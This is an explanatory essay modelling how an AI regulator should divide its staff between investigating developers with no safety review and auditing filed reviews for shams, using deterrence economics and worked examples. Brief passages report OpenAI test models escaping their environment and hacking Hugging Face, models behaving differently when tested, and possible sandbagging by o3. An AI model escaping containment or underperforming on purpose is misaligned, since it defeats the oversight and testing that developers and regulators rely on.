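# How an AI regulator should divide limited effort between new investigations and audits of developers' safety reviews

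## What investigations and review audits are, and why they compete for effort

An AI regulator is a public authority that enforces legal duties on the companies that develop AI models. Several recent laws require these developers to check whether a model is dangerous and to act on the result. To enforce that duty, a regulator can investigate developers that may have skipped the check, or audit the checks that developers report having done to find out whether they were genuine. Both jobs need people who know how developers train and test AI models. Regulators employ few such people, so time they spend on investigations reduces the time available for audits.

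A regulator might have six technical staff and twelve developers to watch. Eight developers have filed descriptions of their safety tests, and four have filed nothing. Those four may have skipped testing, or tested and kept the results to themselves. Some of the eight may have described tests that nobody ran. The companies know that six people cannot examine all twelve of them closely in a year.

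Those figures are invented, but the shortage is real. The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, puts its staff at 145, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The European Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 EU budget. Existing staff also spend some of their time talking with developers about their practices. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to begin with these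 "technical compliance dialogues" and expects if anything to intensify them.

### Genuine reviews, shams and honest mistakes

A safety review is an evaluation of whether a model is dangerous, run or commissioned by its developer, together with the decisions that follow. A review might test how much a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and end in a decision to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards. The definition includes these decisions because test results protect people only if they affect what the developer does.

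A review is genuine if the developer designed and ran it so that it could find serious hazards, and acted on any it found. Its cost, *g*, covers testing, delay and fixes. A sham review exists on paper, but either the developer did not run it as described or it could not have found a serious hazard. It costs *s*, which is less than *g*.

A review can become a sham without starting as a forgery. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, gives the example of a developer that tests only at major checkpoints because frequent testing during training is costly. The review is a sham if the developer still reports the full schedule, but if it reports the shorter one, the review is thin but truthful, and a reader can see what is missing. The paper also gives the example of a developer that removes safety training after release because the model sells better without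 it. The review on file then describes a model that the public no longer uses.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an economic model of AI vendors and their customers, treats visible compliance, verifiable evidence and real reduction of harm as separate goals, and a vendor can comply visibly without reducing harm. Developers' current documents allow for this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, the documents that set out how a company will test its models and respond to the results. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide. A missing threshold does not prove that compliance is a sham, but it makes a sham harder to recognise because no result clearly counts as a failure.

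A genuine review can also be wrong. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a developer that tests in good faith may record a safe result for an unsafe model. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) studies this problem under the name "observer effects". Careful evaluators sometimes anticipate it. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, warned that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which cites the case, adds that METR also reported limited access to information it needed to interpret its results. METR's review was honest about its limits, and would remain so even if o3 had later turned out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested.

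Whether a review is a sham therefore depends on what the developer did and knew when it ran the review. The model's later behaviour is at most a reason to examine the review. This standard is fairer to developers, and it also helps deter shams. If a regulator punishes honest mistakes, a careful developer faces a penalty that it cannot avoid by taking care, so it has less reason to run a genuine review instead of a sham. The difference between an honest mistake and a sham is not always clear. For example, a developer that has seen its model recognise tests, and files a clean result without mentioning it, has come close to running a sham, whatever it intended at the start.

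### What each activity can discover

A new investigation is a case that a regulator opens against a developer to find out whether it released a hazardous model or failed to review one. It tends to begin with something visible, such as an accident, a complaint or a tip from an employee. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI tools. California's attorney general announced an investigation in September and sued in November, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Although these remain allegations, they show that a case that starts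 with one break-in can extend to how the company tests its models.

It also started after the harm, and investigations can be slow. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation law, notes that almost two years passed between the EU's opening of proceedings against the platform X and its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. The survey infers that work on this scale may limit how many investigations a regulator can run at once.

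Developers that have had no visible accident tend to escape attention. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes 13 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with the highest levels of autonomy. The developers of only four disclosed any safety evaluation. The other nine may have been thoroughly tested without the results being published, but an outsider cannot tell, so a regulator would have to ask about each one. A filing duty (a legal duty to submit or publish a safety review) solves this problem because the regulator can see from the register which reviews are missing.

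ASafety reviews can be filed as required and still be untrue, so the regulator also needs review audits, which check whether a completed review was genuine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" more broadly, to mean independent outsiders verifying a developer's safety and security claims and practices, but their case for it also applies to review audits. They argue that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold in other settings, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Only someone with access to non-public material can settle these points. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, likewise objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify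 claims such as evaluation results.

A review audit has its own gaps. It starts from a review on file, so it never finds a developer that filed nothing. It can correctly pass a review that was done in good faith but reached the wrong conclusion, leaving a dangerous model in use. A developer determined to deceive auditors may also pass. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

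### One pool of effort

Two rates describe what the regulator does with its staff. The investigation rate, *q*, is the probability that it investigates a developer without a review. The audit rate, *a*, is the probability that it audits a completed review. Both draw on a fixed enforcement capacity, *B*:

B = k_q q + k_a a

Here k_q and k_a are the effort needed per unit of each rate. Suppose the six-person regulator needs one person's working year to raise either rate by ten percentage points. Its staff can then raise the two rates by a combined 60 points. They could investigate half of the developers that have no review on file and audit a tenth of the reviews that are on file, or investigate a tenth and audit half.

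The two activities overlap at the edges. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* sorts them into two sets. One covered model safety, security and external evaluations, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The first set looks like the start of a review audit. The second is a pursuit of missing documents, though a training-data summary is not a safety review. Sending such requests takes little effort, but judging the replies, and perhaps testing the model, takes much more, and the same few specialists have to handle both sets.

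### Deterrence as an expected penalty

Enforcement has several aims, including stopping a live hazard, learning how models fail and compensating victims, but the split of effort in the following sections is the one that deters most. Deterrence means that a developer does the genuine review because the alternatives look worse to it.

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Deterrence then depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. An offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the product of the two, which is the expected penalty, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million deters them as much as a certain loss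 of $10 million.

Suppose a genuine review costs a developer $25 million, and skipping it costs $100 million if the regulator finds out and nothing otherwise. The expected penalty is $10 million at an investigation rate of 10 per cent, so the developer skips the review. If the rate rises to 30 per cent, the expected penalty is $30 million and the review is cheaper.

Becker asked the broader question of how much a society should spend on enforcement, given that catching and punishing offenders is costly. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises the answer as an optimal amount of crime, greater than zero. A regulator with a fixed staff only has to choose how to divide its effort, because the total is already set.

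How well audits deter a developer depends on how likely the developer thinks an audit is. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that cannot see its inspector's capacity and learns about it from whether audits take place. After a long enough run of missed audits, every calculating firm in the model breaks the rules, even though a functioning inspector is working as hard as it can. Published audit rates that the regulator's staff cannot deliver would therefore lose their effect, probably within a few years.

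### The developer's three options

The sham gives the developer a third choice besides reviewing or not, with its own cost and risk. The no-review penalty, *F_n*, is what a developer loses when the regulator catches it without a genuine review, and the sham penalty, *F_s*, is what it loses when the regulator catches it with a sham. The two can differ, and both include lost business and forced withdrawals as well as fines. California's law on advanced models, for example, penalises both the failure to publish required documents and materially false statements about compliance, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

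Much also depends on how far a review on file shields the developer. The review credit, *m*, is the share of the no-review penalty that such a review removes unless the regulator shows it to be a sham: 0 is no protection and 1 is full protection. Take full protection, set both penalties at $100 million, let a sham cost $2 million, and assume that every investigation or audit uncovers the truth. The six-person regulator can then produce quite different results with the same staff:

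| Investigation rate | Audit rate | Expected cost of no review | Expected cost of a sham | Cost of a genuine review | Cheapest for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | $50m | $12m | $25m | Sham |
| 10% | 50% | $10m | $52m | $25m | No review |
| 30% | 30% | $30m | $32m | $25m | Genuine review |

If the regulator puts most of its staff on investigations, skipping a safety review becomes risky, so the developer files a fake one. If it moves those staff to audits, faking becomes risky and the developer stops filing reviews. Either way the public gets no genuine review, and in the first case the regulator may believe its approach is working because the register fills with reviews.

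The cheaper of the two wrong options sets the deterrence threshold, *t*, which is the highest cost of a genuine review at which a developer still prefers to do one. The threshold is $12 million in the first row, $10 million in the second and $30 million in the third. An even split does best of the three here because the two activities cost the same and the penalties are equal. The best split changes with the costs and penalties, and the next section derives the formula for it.

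The idea that offenders switch between offences is old. Becker let the number of offences of one kind depend on the penalties for competing offences, and pointed to evidence that offenders do substitute among them. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an auditor who can check only one of many targets and commits in advance to a probability of checking each. An adversary who knows those probabilities attacks wherever it gains most. The main example is a hospital whose employees may snoop in patients' records. This is some way from a developer choosing between an empty file and a false one, but the structure is the same. When the auditor has chosen its best strategy and some punishment is in force, the adversary would do equally well attacking any target that might be checked as attacking the one it chooses. This is because further checking of a target that is already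 less attractive to the adversary would waste effort.

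## How to calculate the split that deters most

Economists do not appear to have published a model of exactly this split, in which a developer can respond by skipping its review or faking it. The simple model below combines standard parts of enforcement economics: each offence has an expected penalty, the regulator has a limited budget, and the developer picks whatever costs it least.

The most similar published model is about income tax. *Searching for Ghosts* (Erard and Ho, 1999) models taxpayers who can file an honest return, file a false one, or file nothing and become what tax officials call ghosts. The tax agency catches false returns at one rate and ghosts at another, and ghosts avoid the burden of filing. In this model, people are more likely to become ghosts when filing is more of a burden and when the agency is less likely to find them. They are also more likely to do so when the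 agency audits more returns, because a false return is then more likely to be caught. However, Erard and Ho took both rates as given and used the model to study who the ghosts were and how much they owed.

Other models leave out different parts of the regulator's problem. In a 2004 model by Avenhaus and Kilgour, described in *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), an inspector divides a fixed amount of effort between two parties. That inspector chooses whom to inspect, but the AI regulator also has to choose what to look for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models how much AI companies spend on safety, but it assumes perfect enforcement at a fixed administrative cost, so there is no effort to divide. In *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, Poggi and Strulovici (2020) asked how to make firms examine dangerous products before launch, which is very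 close to the purpose of a safety review. But the penalties they studied apply only if damage occurs, and no inspector has to look for missing or false examinations.

### The baseline model

The baseline assumes that having a review on file fully protects a developer, so investigators pursue only developers without one, and only auditors can catch a sham review. This is a strong assumption, but the law often gives similar protection. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec found that United States law, in fields from environmental to health care law, reduces or removes an organisation's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance structure, although there is little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct.

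Each of the developer's options then has a simple expected cost:

- a genuine review costs g
- no review costs q F_n, the investigation rate times the no-review penalty
- a sham costs s + a F_s, the price of producing it plus the audit rate times the sham penalty

The cheaper of the last two sets the deterrence threshold:

t = the smaller of q F_n and s + a F_s

The regulator should make the threshold t as high as its enforcement capacity allows. It does not need to know what a genuine review costs each developer. As long as all developers face the same penalties and pay the same price for a sham review, raising t can only increase the number that do genuine reviews, however their costs are distributed.

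The baseline keeps the earlier assumptions that developers are risk-neutral and that every check uncovers the truth (an audit method that missed half of all shams would need twice the audit rate to deter as well). It also requires the regulator to set its two rates in advance, announce them and keep to them, which is difficult. *Opportunistic competition law enforcement* models a competition authority that cannot commit itself to an investigation strategy. The authority chooses cases to stop current offences rather than to deter offences, and may end up with a worse strategy as a result.

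An AI regulator would probably feel this temptation most with audits. If deterrence works, many audits find a genuine review and produce no case, and managers may wonder why they are paying for them. But in the model of *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, even a clean audit does some good, because it gives the firm evidence that the inspector can still audit.

### Why skipping and faking should cost the same

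Suppose that at the current split a sham is cheaper for developers than filing nothing. The sham then sets the threshold, and some of the effort that goes into investigations is wasted, because it makes an option that developers already reject even less attractive. If the regulator moves a little of that effort to audits, the expected cost of a sham rises and so does the threshold. The expected cost of skipping falls, but this does no harm while skipping is still the dearer of the two. The same argument runs in the other direction if skipping is cheaper. The regulator can keep improving the split until the two costs meet:

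q F_n = s + a F_s

Rearranging gives the audit rate that goes with any investigation rate:

a = (q F_n − s) / F_s

The regulator also has to stay within its capacity, B = k_q q + k_a a. Putting the expression for a into this budget and multiplying through by F_s gives

B F_s + k_a s = q (k_q F_s + k_a F_n)

and so the best rates are

q = (B F_s + k_a s) / (k_q F_s + k_a F_n)

a = (B F_n − k_q s) / (k_q F_s + k_a F_n)

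The threshold is then q F_n.

The formula for a turns negative when B F_n is less than k_q s. An audit rate can't be negative, so the regulator sets a = 0 and puts all its effort into investigations. This happens when its capacity is so small, or a sham so expensive, that developers would rather file nothing than pay for a sham, even one that is never audited. The threshold is then B F_n / k_q. Audits alone are never the best choice, because they always give a threshold of zero. A developer can avoid them by filing nothing.

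The equal costs match the result of Blocki and colleagues, whose adversary is indifferent between the targets that the auditor might check. Targets that the auditor never checks correspond to a = 0. Their model can also include a dummy target with no costs, to represent an adversary's decision not to break the rules.

For the six-person regulator in the earlier table, where a sham costs $2 million, the formulas give an investigation rate of 31 per cent and an audit rate of 29 per cent. The threshold is $31 million, slightly better than the $30 million from an even split. The regulator can audit a little less than it investigates because the cost of a sham is itself a partial deterrent.

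### A worked example

Investigations and audits are unlikely to take the same effort. An auditor starts with the developer's written account of what it says it did. An investigator may start with nothing, and some investigations will lead to developers that did a genuine review but didn't disclose it. Tax agencies have the same problem. Erard and Ho report that US Internal Revenue Service agents looked for 23,286 people with no tax return on record for 1988 and located 18,689. The pool included late filers and people who had no duty to file. An AI regulator has far fewer developers to look for and can find most of them easily, but it still has to establish what happened inside each company.

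So let an investigation take three times as much effort as an audit. In units of ten working years, the six-person regulator has B = 0.6, with k_q = 3 and k_a = 1. One person can raise the audit rate by ten percentage points or the investigation rate by three and a third. Set both penalties at $10 million and let a sham cost $1 million. With money in millions, the formulas give

q = (0.6 × 10 + 1 × 1) / (3 × 10 + 1 × 10) = 7/40 = 0.175

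a = (0.6 × 10 − 3 × 1) / (3 × 10 + 1 × 10) = 3/40 = 0.075

The expected cost of skipping a review is 0.175 × $10 million = $1.75 million, and the expected cost of a sham review is $1 million + 0.075 × $10 million = $1.75 million. A developer therefore does a genuine review if it costs up to $1.75 million. Investigations take 0.525 of the 0.6 units of effort, and audits take the remaining 0.075, which is 12.5 per cent of the total.

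| Staff on investigations | Staff on audits | Investigation rate | Audit rate | Expected cost of no review | Expected cost of a sham | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 20% | 0% | $2m | $1m | $1m |
| 5.25 | 0.75 | 17.5% | 7.5% | $1.75m | $1.75m | $1.75m |
| 3 | 3 | 10% | 30% | $1m | $4m | $1m |
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 60% | $0 | $7m | $0 |

Spending three-quarters of one person's time on audits raises the threshold from $1 million to $1.75 million. An even split deters no more than having no auditors, because half the staff then work on making sham reviews very expensive, and developers can avoid that expense by filing no review at all.

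Counting people gives the same answer. The regulator needs three more investigators to raise the expected cost of skipping by $1 million, and one more auditor to raise the expected cost of a sham by the same amount. The first $1 million of threshold takes only the three investigators, because a sham costs that much even without audits. After that, the regulator has to raise both costs together, which takes four people per $1 million. Its remaining three people raise the threshold by another $0.75 million.

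By this way of counting, the best split also changes as a regulator grows. With three people or fewer, it should do no audits. With six, audits should take 12.5 per cent of the effort. With twelve, nine people are left after the first three, so the threshold is $3.25 million and audits should take 18.75 per cent. The share keeps rising towards 25 per cent because audits take 25 per cent of the effort of each added group of four. A young regulator may therefore be right to spend almost all its effort on investigations, but it should raise the share for audits as it hires.

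The split depends on relative, not absolute, amounts of money. If the penalties were $100 million and a sham cost $10 million, the best rates would stay at 17.5 and 7.5 per cent, and the threshold would be $17.5 million.

Some developers will still find a genuine review too expensive. One whose review would cost $3 million gains from breaking the rules at any of these splits, and at the best split it loses the same amount by skipping the review as by faking it. The regulator may care which it does, because a fake review can mislead customers and other authorities as well as the regulator. Punishment can influence which harmful act people choose even when it doesn't stop them from committing one, an effect that *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* analyses under the name "marginal deterrence". Because the losses are equal here, a tiny increase in the audit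 rate would make skipping the better choice for these developers and would barely lower the threshold.

### When a sham costs nothing

The $1 million cost of a sham in the example pays people to write plausible documents and answer questions about them. AI may soon do most of this work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) predicted that AI systems will be able to perform many compliance tasks cheaply, including running safety evaluations, compiling and filing transparency reports, and corresponding with regulators. The paper was concerned with making honest compliance less of a burden, but the same systems would also be able to write reports of evaluations that never took place.

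Let s fall to zero and leave everything else in the example as it was. Both rates become

q = a = (0.6 × 10) / (3 × 10 + 1 × 10) = 6/40 = 0.15

The threshold falls from $1.75 million to $1.5 million, and audits now take 0.15 of the 0.6 units of effort, or 25 per cent. The cost of a sham review no longer adds any deterrence, so the regulator needs a group of four people for every $1 million of the threshold, counting from zero. Its six people therefore give a threshold of $1.5 million.

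This loss is modest only if the regulator adjusts its split. If it keeps the old one, with an audit rate of 7.5 per cent, a free sham has an expected cost of $0.75 million and the threshold falls to that level. For a regulator that does no audits, the threshold falls from $1 million to zero, because a developer can get complete protection for nothing. Neither regulator would see much sign of trouble, since cheaper paperwork would probably bring in more filings.

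Automation should also make genuine reviews cheaper. In the example, a developer near the old threshold would keep reviewing if its own costs also fell by $250,000, as much as the threshold did. Whether they would depends on what the review involves. O'Keefe and Frazier expect some tasks to stay expensive, such as tests in which people try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. A required wait, such as their example of six months in which a developer may not distribute a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), costs just as much after automation as before. The cost of a genuine review includes the delay and the fixes that follow a bad result, and faster report writing does little to reduce the cost of holding back a product. A sham involves neither delay nor fixes, so automation will probably cut its cost by a larger proportion.

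O'Keefe and Frazier also argue that automated compliance works best if regulators automate some of their own work. In the baseline with free shams, halving the effort per audit would bring the threshold back up to about $1.71 million. Halving the effort per investigation would raise it to $2.4 million, because investigations take up three-quarters of the staff. The regulator in this example therefore gains much more from automating investigations, although automating audits is more tempting because AI can read a filed document more easily than it can find out what happened at a company that filed nothing.

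### Earlier models of divided enforcement

Economists have studied other ways of dividing enforcement effort, and their results differ from the baseline mainly because they make different assumptions about what an offender can do.

Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, compared two ways of catching offences that vary in severity. A regulator can match its investigation effort to the severity of an offence, but it must monitor before it knows how severe an offence is. They concluded that if some offences go unreported or investigations are too costly, the regulator should deter small offences by monitoring alone, with fines that rise with severity. For large offences, it should vary the investigation rate with severity and set fines at the maximum.

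A review audit resembles monitoring in that the auditor picks a review before knowing whether it is false, or how badly. An investigation that follows an accident can be scaled to the damage. Mookherjee and Png's result might therefore support using audits for minor departures from a testing plan and saving investigators for releases that put many people at risk. But their result concerns how serious an offence is, while the baseline concerns which of two offences a developer commits. Even if skipping a review and faking one are equally serious, the regulator needs a separate activity to catch each.

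*Specific versus General Enforcement of Law* (Shavell 1991) draws a distinction that fits more closely. Specific effort catches people who commit one type of harmful act, while general effort, such as a police patrol, catches people who commit any of several. If all effort is specific, the best sanctions are extreme for every act, because an authority can look for each act less often and make up for it with a heavier punishment. With general effort, the best sanctions rise with the harm and become extreme only for the worst acts, because a patrol frequent enough to deter serious crimes also deters small ones without extreme punishments.

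In the baseline, both activities are specific, meaning that investigators find only missing reviews and auditors find only shams. Real staff are less specialised. An expert who finds an obvious hazard while testing a released model learns something about the developer whether or not it filed a review, although the law determines how far the expert can follow this up. In the working-paper version of the same article, Shavell (1989) also considered effort that is both general and specific, which probably best describes the work of a small AI regulator. The more its two activities overlap, the less it has to cut one to do more of the other.

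*Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) comes closer to the problem of false filings. It models a tax authority that divides its budget between auditing firms' profits and checking the data that firms report about themselves. The authority uses the data to sort firms into classes, such as firms whose research spending qualifies for special treatment, and audits low profit reports more widely in some classes than in others. If it accepted the data without checking, a firm could falsely claim to belong to a leniently treated class and also declare less profit.

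To prevent this, the authority has to find the highest profit level at which it audits any class, and cover every report below that level in all classes. Each of these reports faces either a profit audit or a data check, in both cases with probability 1/π, where π is the penalty per dollar of evaded tax. If the penalty is twice the evaded tax, for example, the probability is one half, and the expected penalty equals the tax that the firm would save. The baseline uses the same reasoning. Because firms will use whichever route is cheaper, the authority has to set its two kinds of check together. Hämäläinen and colleagues conclude that it cannot find the best policy one class at a time.

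They also calculated what happens if an authority skips the data checks. In their illustration, a data check costs 3 per cent as much as a profit audit, and these checks take about 9.5 per cent of the budget. With the checks, using firms' data makes the tax gap (the tax that goes unpaid) about 2 per cent smaller than if the authority ignored the data. If it relies on the data without checking them, the gap is 23 per cent larger than if it had never collected them. The 9.5 per cent figure does not apply to AI, because an audit of a safety review is not thirty times cheaper than an investigation. But an AI regulator that leaves developers alone because they have filed reviews, without auditing those reviews, could likewise do worse than if it had never collected them.

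### Why developers' ability to switch matters

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derived a rule that looks quite different from the baseline's. They studied organisations, such as lenders, that score applicants and can audit the features an applicant might fake. An applicant compares the cost of honest improvement with the cost of each fake, which is the effort of faking plus the expected penalty. The baseline calculates the cost of a sham in the same way. In their example, earning a genuine credential costs an applicant 0.6, while faking an asset report costs 0.2, plus a loss of 2 if the lender detects it. At a detection rate of 5 per cent, the fake costs 0.3 in total, so the applicant cheats. At 40 per cent, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

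Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's rule for a shared budget is to spend on each type of fake, or "channel", until the last dollar spent on each yields the same additional deterrence. A channel that yields less even for the first dollar gets nothing. Economists usually divide a budget this way. But the rule is for a "fixed-channel" case, in which a person who faces more checks on one channel either carries on using it or stops cheating, and never moves to another, so it may not apply to investigations and audits as readily as it seems to.

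Developers can switch between skipping a safety review and faking one. The worked example, with a sham again costing $1 million, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose first that they cannot switch, so half would only ever skip a review and the other half would only ever fake one. The cost of a genuine review is spread evenly between zero and $10 million. Each extra investigator raises the skippers' threshold by a third of a million dollars, while each extra auditor raises the fakers' threshold by $1 million. An extra auditor therefore deters more however the staff are divided, and the rule puts all six people on audits. The fakers' threshold reaches $7 million, so 70 per cent of them do genuine reviews. None of the skippers do, so 35 per cent of all developers comply.

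If developers can choose freely between the two offences, the rule leads to the worst split in the table. With no investigators at work, all developers file nothing, and compliance drops from 35 per cent to zero. Under the baseline's split, the threshold is $1.75 million and 17.5 per cent of developers comply. This is half of what the regulator could expect if developers never switched offences, but it is the most it can achieve when they do.

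Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that without the fixed-channel assumption, the rule holds only for small changes, and the auditor has to recalculate people's options after each one. They also show that the best allocation can lie exactly where an offender is indifferent between two channels, a point that an auditor would miss by considering each channel separately. The best split in the baseline is such a point, because checks on different channels make each other more valuable. Someone with two ways to cheat stops only when neither is worthwhile, so the first audits deter no one if the regulator does not investigate.

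The best allocation is easy to calculate when offenders have only two ways to cheat, as the short formulas above suggest. It can become extremely hard to calculate when they have many overlapping ways to cheat and the budget is capped, because the auditor has to work out which combinations of them to block.

Tax research offers an example of switching between these same two offences. *Auditing ghosts by prosperity signals* (Yaniv, 2003) describes a model of sales tax by Cowell and Gordon. A common recommendation is for the tax agency to audit every firm that declares a turnover below some cut-off and leave the rest alone. Cowell and Gordon showed that firms may respond by not filing instead of declaring the cut-off amount, and that even purely random audits can then work better. The result is theoretical, but the recommendation failed because, like the fixed-channel rule above, it was designed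 for firms that file.

In Yaniv's own model, a rich ghost can also avoid tax officials by living in an apartment, because the officials look for ghosts among villa owners, who can evidently afford to pay tax. If the tax bill is larger than the extra enjoyment a villa would bring, no audit rate among villa owners will make that person pay, and heavy auditing only drives more ghosts into apartments.

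An AI developer may have a similar option, such as releasing its model only in countries where the regulator has no power. The threshold cannot rise above the cost of that option, however the regulator divides its staff. If leaving cost a developer $1.2 million in the worked example, the regulator would reach that limit with 3.8 of its six people, and the other 2.2 would add no deterrence unless the regulator made leaving more expensive.

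## How the legal rule changes the split

The baseline rule fully protects a developer once it has a review on file. Lawmakers can choose other rules, and the best split changes with them. For the same six-person regulator, with penalties of $10 million and sham reviews that cost $1 million, the best split under the baseline put 12.5 per cent of effort into audits and gave a threshold of $1.75 million. Under other rules, the best share for audits can be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent, and the threshold can be anywhere from zero to $7 million.

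Some of these rules come from tort law, which lets people who are harmed sue for compensation. Others are duties that a regulator enforces with fines. A developer that cares only about its expected losses treats the two alike, so the same formulas cover both. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) notes that its analysis of negligence in tort also fits regulatory standards that carry financial penalties.

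### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. A review on file then earns no credit (m = 0). Suppose investigators open cases at the same rate whether or not a developer has filed a review. A developer with a sham risks the full no-review penalty from investigators and the sham penalty from auditors, so its expected cost is

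s + q F_n + a F_s

Skipping the review costs a developer only q F_n. Faking it always costs more, so audits add nothing to deterrence. If all six people work on investigations, the investigation rate is 20 per cent and the threshold is $2 million, $250,000 more than in the baseline.

Developers still have a reason to do genuine reviews under strict liability, because they can fix the hazards they find and avoid paying for them. But the $2 million threshold assumes that a genuine review finds every hazard. If it misses one in five, a careful developer still faces a fifth of the expected penalty, so the review saves it only 80 per cent of $2 million and the threshold falls to $1.6 million. In the baseline, a careful developer pays nothing for hazards that a genuine review misses, so the threshold stays at $1.75 million. Strict liability therefore deters more in this example only if genuine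 reviews miss fewer than one hazard in eight.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability makes companies look for risks, as did an article he wrote with Louis Kaplow the same year. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary of the result, strict liability leads people to gather the socially best amount of information and take the best level of care. A company that pays for all the harm it causes will compare the cost of a study with the harm the study could prevent, which is the same comparison society would make.

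Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this result may not hold when people can buy insurance. Someone who learns about a risk may discover that their activity is dangerous and will be expensive to make safe. Risk-averse people would rather avoid that gamble, and insurance lets them stay ignorant at a predictable price. In the model, some people therefore decline free information, and this can happen under negligence as well as strict liability.

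### Why a company may prefer not to look

Shavell's result also assumes that looking for a risk does not make a lawsuit or a fine more likely. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) point out this assumption in *Environmental Self-Auditing* and describe a case in which it did not hold. During a costly environmental review, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that beer spilled at its Colorado brewery was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's health department then used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise.

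The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described this problem for companies that monitor their employees in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Arlen and Kraakman (1997) give an example in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. If a company does not monitor its staff, five of them break the law and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay for one offence. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so it expects to pay for one and a half offences, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine does not change the company's choice, because the expected fines grow in proportion in both cases.

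Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that conventional fines cannot give a company the right incentives both to look for a hazard and to fix it. Suppose a hazard would do $12 million of harm. The authorities have a 60 per cent chance of catching the company if it has looked for the hazard, because looking leaves records, and a 30 per cent chance if it has not. If the fine is $20 million, a company that has looked but not fixed the hazard can expect to pay $12 million. This equals the harm, so the company fixes the hazard whenever fixing costs less than that. Now suppose looking costs $1 million and fixing costs $9 million. Society would gain $2 million if the company did both. But doing both would cost the company $10 million, while never looking would cost it only $6 million in expected fines.

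A company is also deterred from looking for hazards because some would cost more to fix than the harm they do. It would leave such a hazard in place, so finding it only makes a fine more likely. A negligence rule removes this second deterrent, because leaving such a hazard alone is not negligent, but the first deterrent remains.

In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, the solution is to set a higher fine for companies that did not look. In the example above, fining them $40 million would raise the expected cost of ignorance to $12 million, so looking and fixing for $10 million would be cheaper. However, the authorities seldom know which companies looked.

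They may, however, be able to infer it from how they discovered the hazard. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's own illustration, the authorities catch 30 per cent of companies that looked, usually with the help of a revealing document, and 15 per cent of companies that did not, usually without one. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm they do. (The article prints "one-third" for the lower fine, but its totals only work with one and a third.)

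An AI regulator could apply the same idea by setting a lower penalty for a hazard it finds in a developer's test records than for one it discovers through an accident. A developer could also get the lower penalty with a convincing sham review, so the regulator would still need auditors.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects developers of the most advanced models to face these same pressures. A developer can cite its tests as proof that it was careful, but the same tests may help victims prove that the model caused their injury and that the developer knew it could. Proof that the developer knew can lead to punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying in AI because the companies that create the risks hold so much of the expertise needed to understand them.

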